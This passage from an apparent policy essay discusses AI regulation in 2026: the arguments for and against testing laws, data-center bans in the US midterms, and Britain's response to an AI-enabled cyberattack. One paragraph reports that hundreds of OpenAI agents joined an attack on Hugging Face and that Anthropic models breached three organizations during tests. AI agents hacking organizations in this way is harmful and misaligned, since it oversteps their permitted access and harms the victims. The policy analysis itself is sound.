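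Scholars at Brookings, a Washington think tank, have reached different conclusions. Mark MacCarthy has argued that policymakers should give present harms priority over speculation about extinction, while Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, called in 2023 for a new federal agency to oversee AI. In 2026 Brookings gathered its scholars' views under the title *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (Brookings).

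### Replies to the case for restraint

A probability can be unreliable without being low. Suppose a testing law cost \$5 billion a year and reduced the chance of a \$10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The law would be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.5 percent a year. To reject it, a skeptic who thinks Amodei's one in four is absurd would still need to be confident that the annual risk was below one in 200. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the reduction of a tenth is also a guess. They therefore prefer measures that make sense under many assumptions, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. That puts them close to level 2, so they disagree with Amodei mainly about powers to stop a model.

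Existing law mostly acts after harm has occurred. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only up to the amount they could lose. A company worth \$1 trillion would be just as bankrupt after causing \$1 trillion of damage as after causing \$10 trillion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. This limit matters less for ordinary harms, where companies can afford to pay the damages.

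The fear of state power is a serious objection, but the lack of a law didn't protect Anthropic, whose models the government took offline for nineteen days. A statute with a published standard and a judge to apply it could have made the shutdown harder. But it would also give every future administration a clearer power to act, and courts often defer to the government when it mentions national security. The risk of abuse is therefore a reason to draft the power narrowly, and it hardly applies to disclosure rules.

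Early rules that turn out to be wrong don't have to be permanent. Congress could set a testing requirement to expire after five years unless lawmakers voted to renew it, which would follow Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible. An expiry date would work less well for a ban, because researchers and investors who left the industry might not come back.

### The agent intrusions of summer 2026

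If governments had mainly been waiting for visible harm, their behavior should have changed in the second half of 2026. For each of three events, the table shows what officials said or proposed afterward and what became law.

| Event | Speeches, plans and bills | Law by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' intrusions, disclosed in July | Bills on shutdown powers and liability | No federal statute |
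| US midterm elections, November 3 | Senate vote to advance a bill on permits and electricity costs | More than 40 local restrictions on data centers |
| Cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions department, late November | New cabinet committee; proposed G20 agreement | None |

METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during tests. These incidents resembled what the developers had warned about, but they were modest focusing events because nobody died, few ordinary people lost anything, and OpenAI's part in the attack became known only days afterwards.

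Members of Congress responded with proposals. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, Crowell & Moring lists bills from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and from Representative Trahan that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants stricter rules, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation built more support in Congress than anything else. But he guesses that overcoming Trump's veto would take another demonstration at least as shocking.

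The order of events doesn't fit the theory very well. The government's strongest action, the export controls on Anthropic, came in June, before these incidents became public. A voluntary accord came after them. California had also passed its disclosure law without waiting for a disaster, and the American government did the same when it restricted risky DNA experiments and CFC sprays. Governments can therefore act without visible harm, and harm on the scale of the summer's intrusions wasn't enough to produce a federal law within five months. For comparison, the sulfanilamide deaths led to a federal law in about eight months.

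Public opinion already favored regulation. A September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites a finding that four in five want safety rules even if they slow development, but Gallup had reported the same share in 2025, a year before the intrusions. Even support that broad can have little effect on Congress if voters choose their representatives for other reasons.

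### Data centers in the midterm elections

In the November elections, many voters treated AI as a reason to choose a candidate. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Seventy-six percent opposed a new data center in their community. Voters ranked the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher. Wiblin puts AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the Democrats' victory.

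Local measures to limit data centers did even better. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted 41 measures, and the restrictive side won all but one. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* later counted 44 approved restrictions and one vote in favor of data centers, in a small North Dakota town. In Sunbury, Ohio, 79 percent approved a ban on large facilities. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

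These votes changed the law, and some of the bans would be level 5 measures if they applied to AI itself. But they restrict data centers in particular towns and don't require anyone to test a model. Ohio had more than 200 projects planned or under construction. Those that already have permits will mostly go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The state already had 125 local moratoriums before the new measures took effect, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026).

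Voters' reasons for opposing data centers had little to do with catastrophe. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and only some of them would have been thinking of a disaster.

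Electricity bills may matter more than the 10 percent suggests, because complaints about a data center's energy use could have been counted in another category. Well before the agents' intrusions, AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) described electricity costs as a key issue in elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia. In Georgia, household bills had risen six times in two years, and Democrats unseated two Republican members of the commission that regulates utilities.

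The two kinds of concern overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centers nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. People who dislike AI can vote on a data center but not on a training run. Their dislike may come from fear of losing a job as easily as from fear of losing control of the technology.

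Congress has moved faster on electricity than on dangerous models. On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from costs caused by data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would also change federal permit rules, so some senators may have supported it because they want more construction. No frontier safety bill has had a floor vote in either chamber.

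The election may still help those bills, because it changed who will vote on them. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a seat in the House. Michigan elected Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, to the Senate. Candidates who won by opposing data centers have less reason to fear the AI industry's campaign money, whatever their voters' motives.

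### Britain after the November cyberattack

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced on November 27 that some of its online services were down, and later confirmed a cyberattack. Pension and benefit payments continued, but people couldn't reach some of their accounts. On November 30, before investigators had finished their work, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of Parliament that the attackers had used AI tools, citing the "speed and nature of the activity", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* adds that in other recent attacks with AI tools, the National Cyber Security Centre had found faster, cheaper and more persistent attempts to exploit old kinds of weakness, but no new kinds.

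When Burnham took office in July, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. After the attack he promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international agreement that keeps humans in control of it. The attack may have prompted these promises, but so may a letter he received that same weekend from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. His conversations with Amodei and Hassabis may also have influenced him.

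Some of the government's plans were older still. On October 12, the Cabinet Office had announced protective measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). These included changes to legislation, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). A few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. The attack made AI more urgent for the prime minister, but his speech did not settle that disagreement.

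Burnham wants other countries to accept four principles: human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. They would become the "Manchester Compact" at a summit on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. If the institute is right about the speed of progress, a year is a long time to wait for an agreement that may not be binding.

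The law closest to passing is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced a year before the attack. It would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies strengthen their defenses and report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The bill would also cover data centers, but it wouldn't make a developer test a model or disclose its dangers. Stuart Harvey, who runs a British data company, told ITPro that Britain could require such openness from any AI developers that want to operate there, without waiting for their permission.
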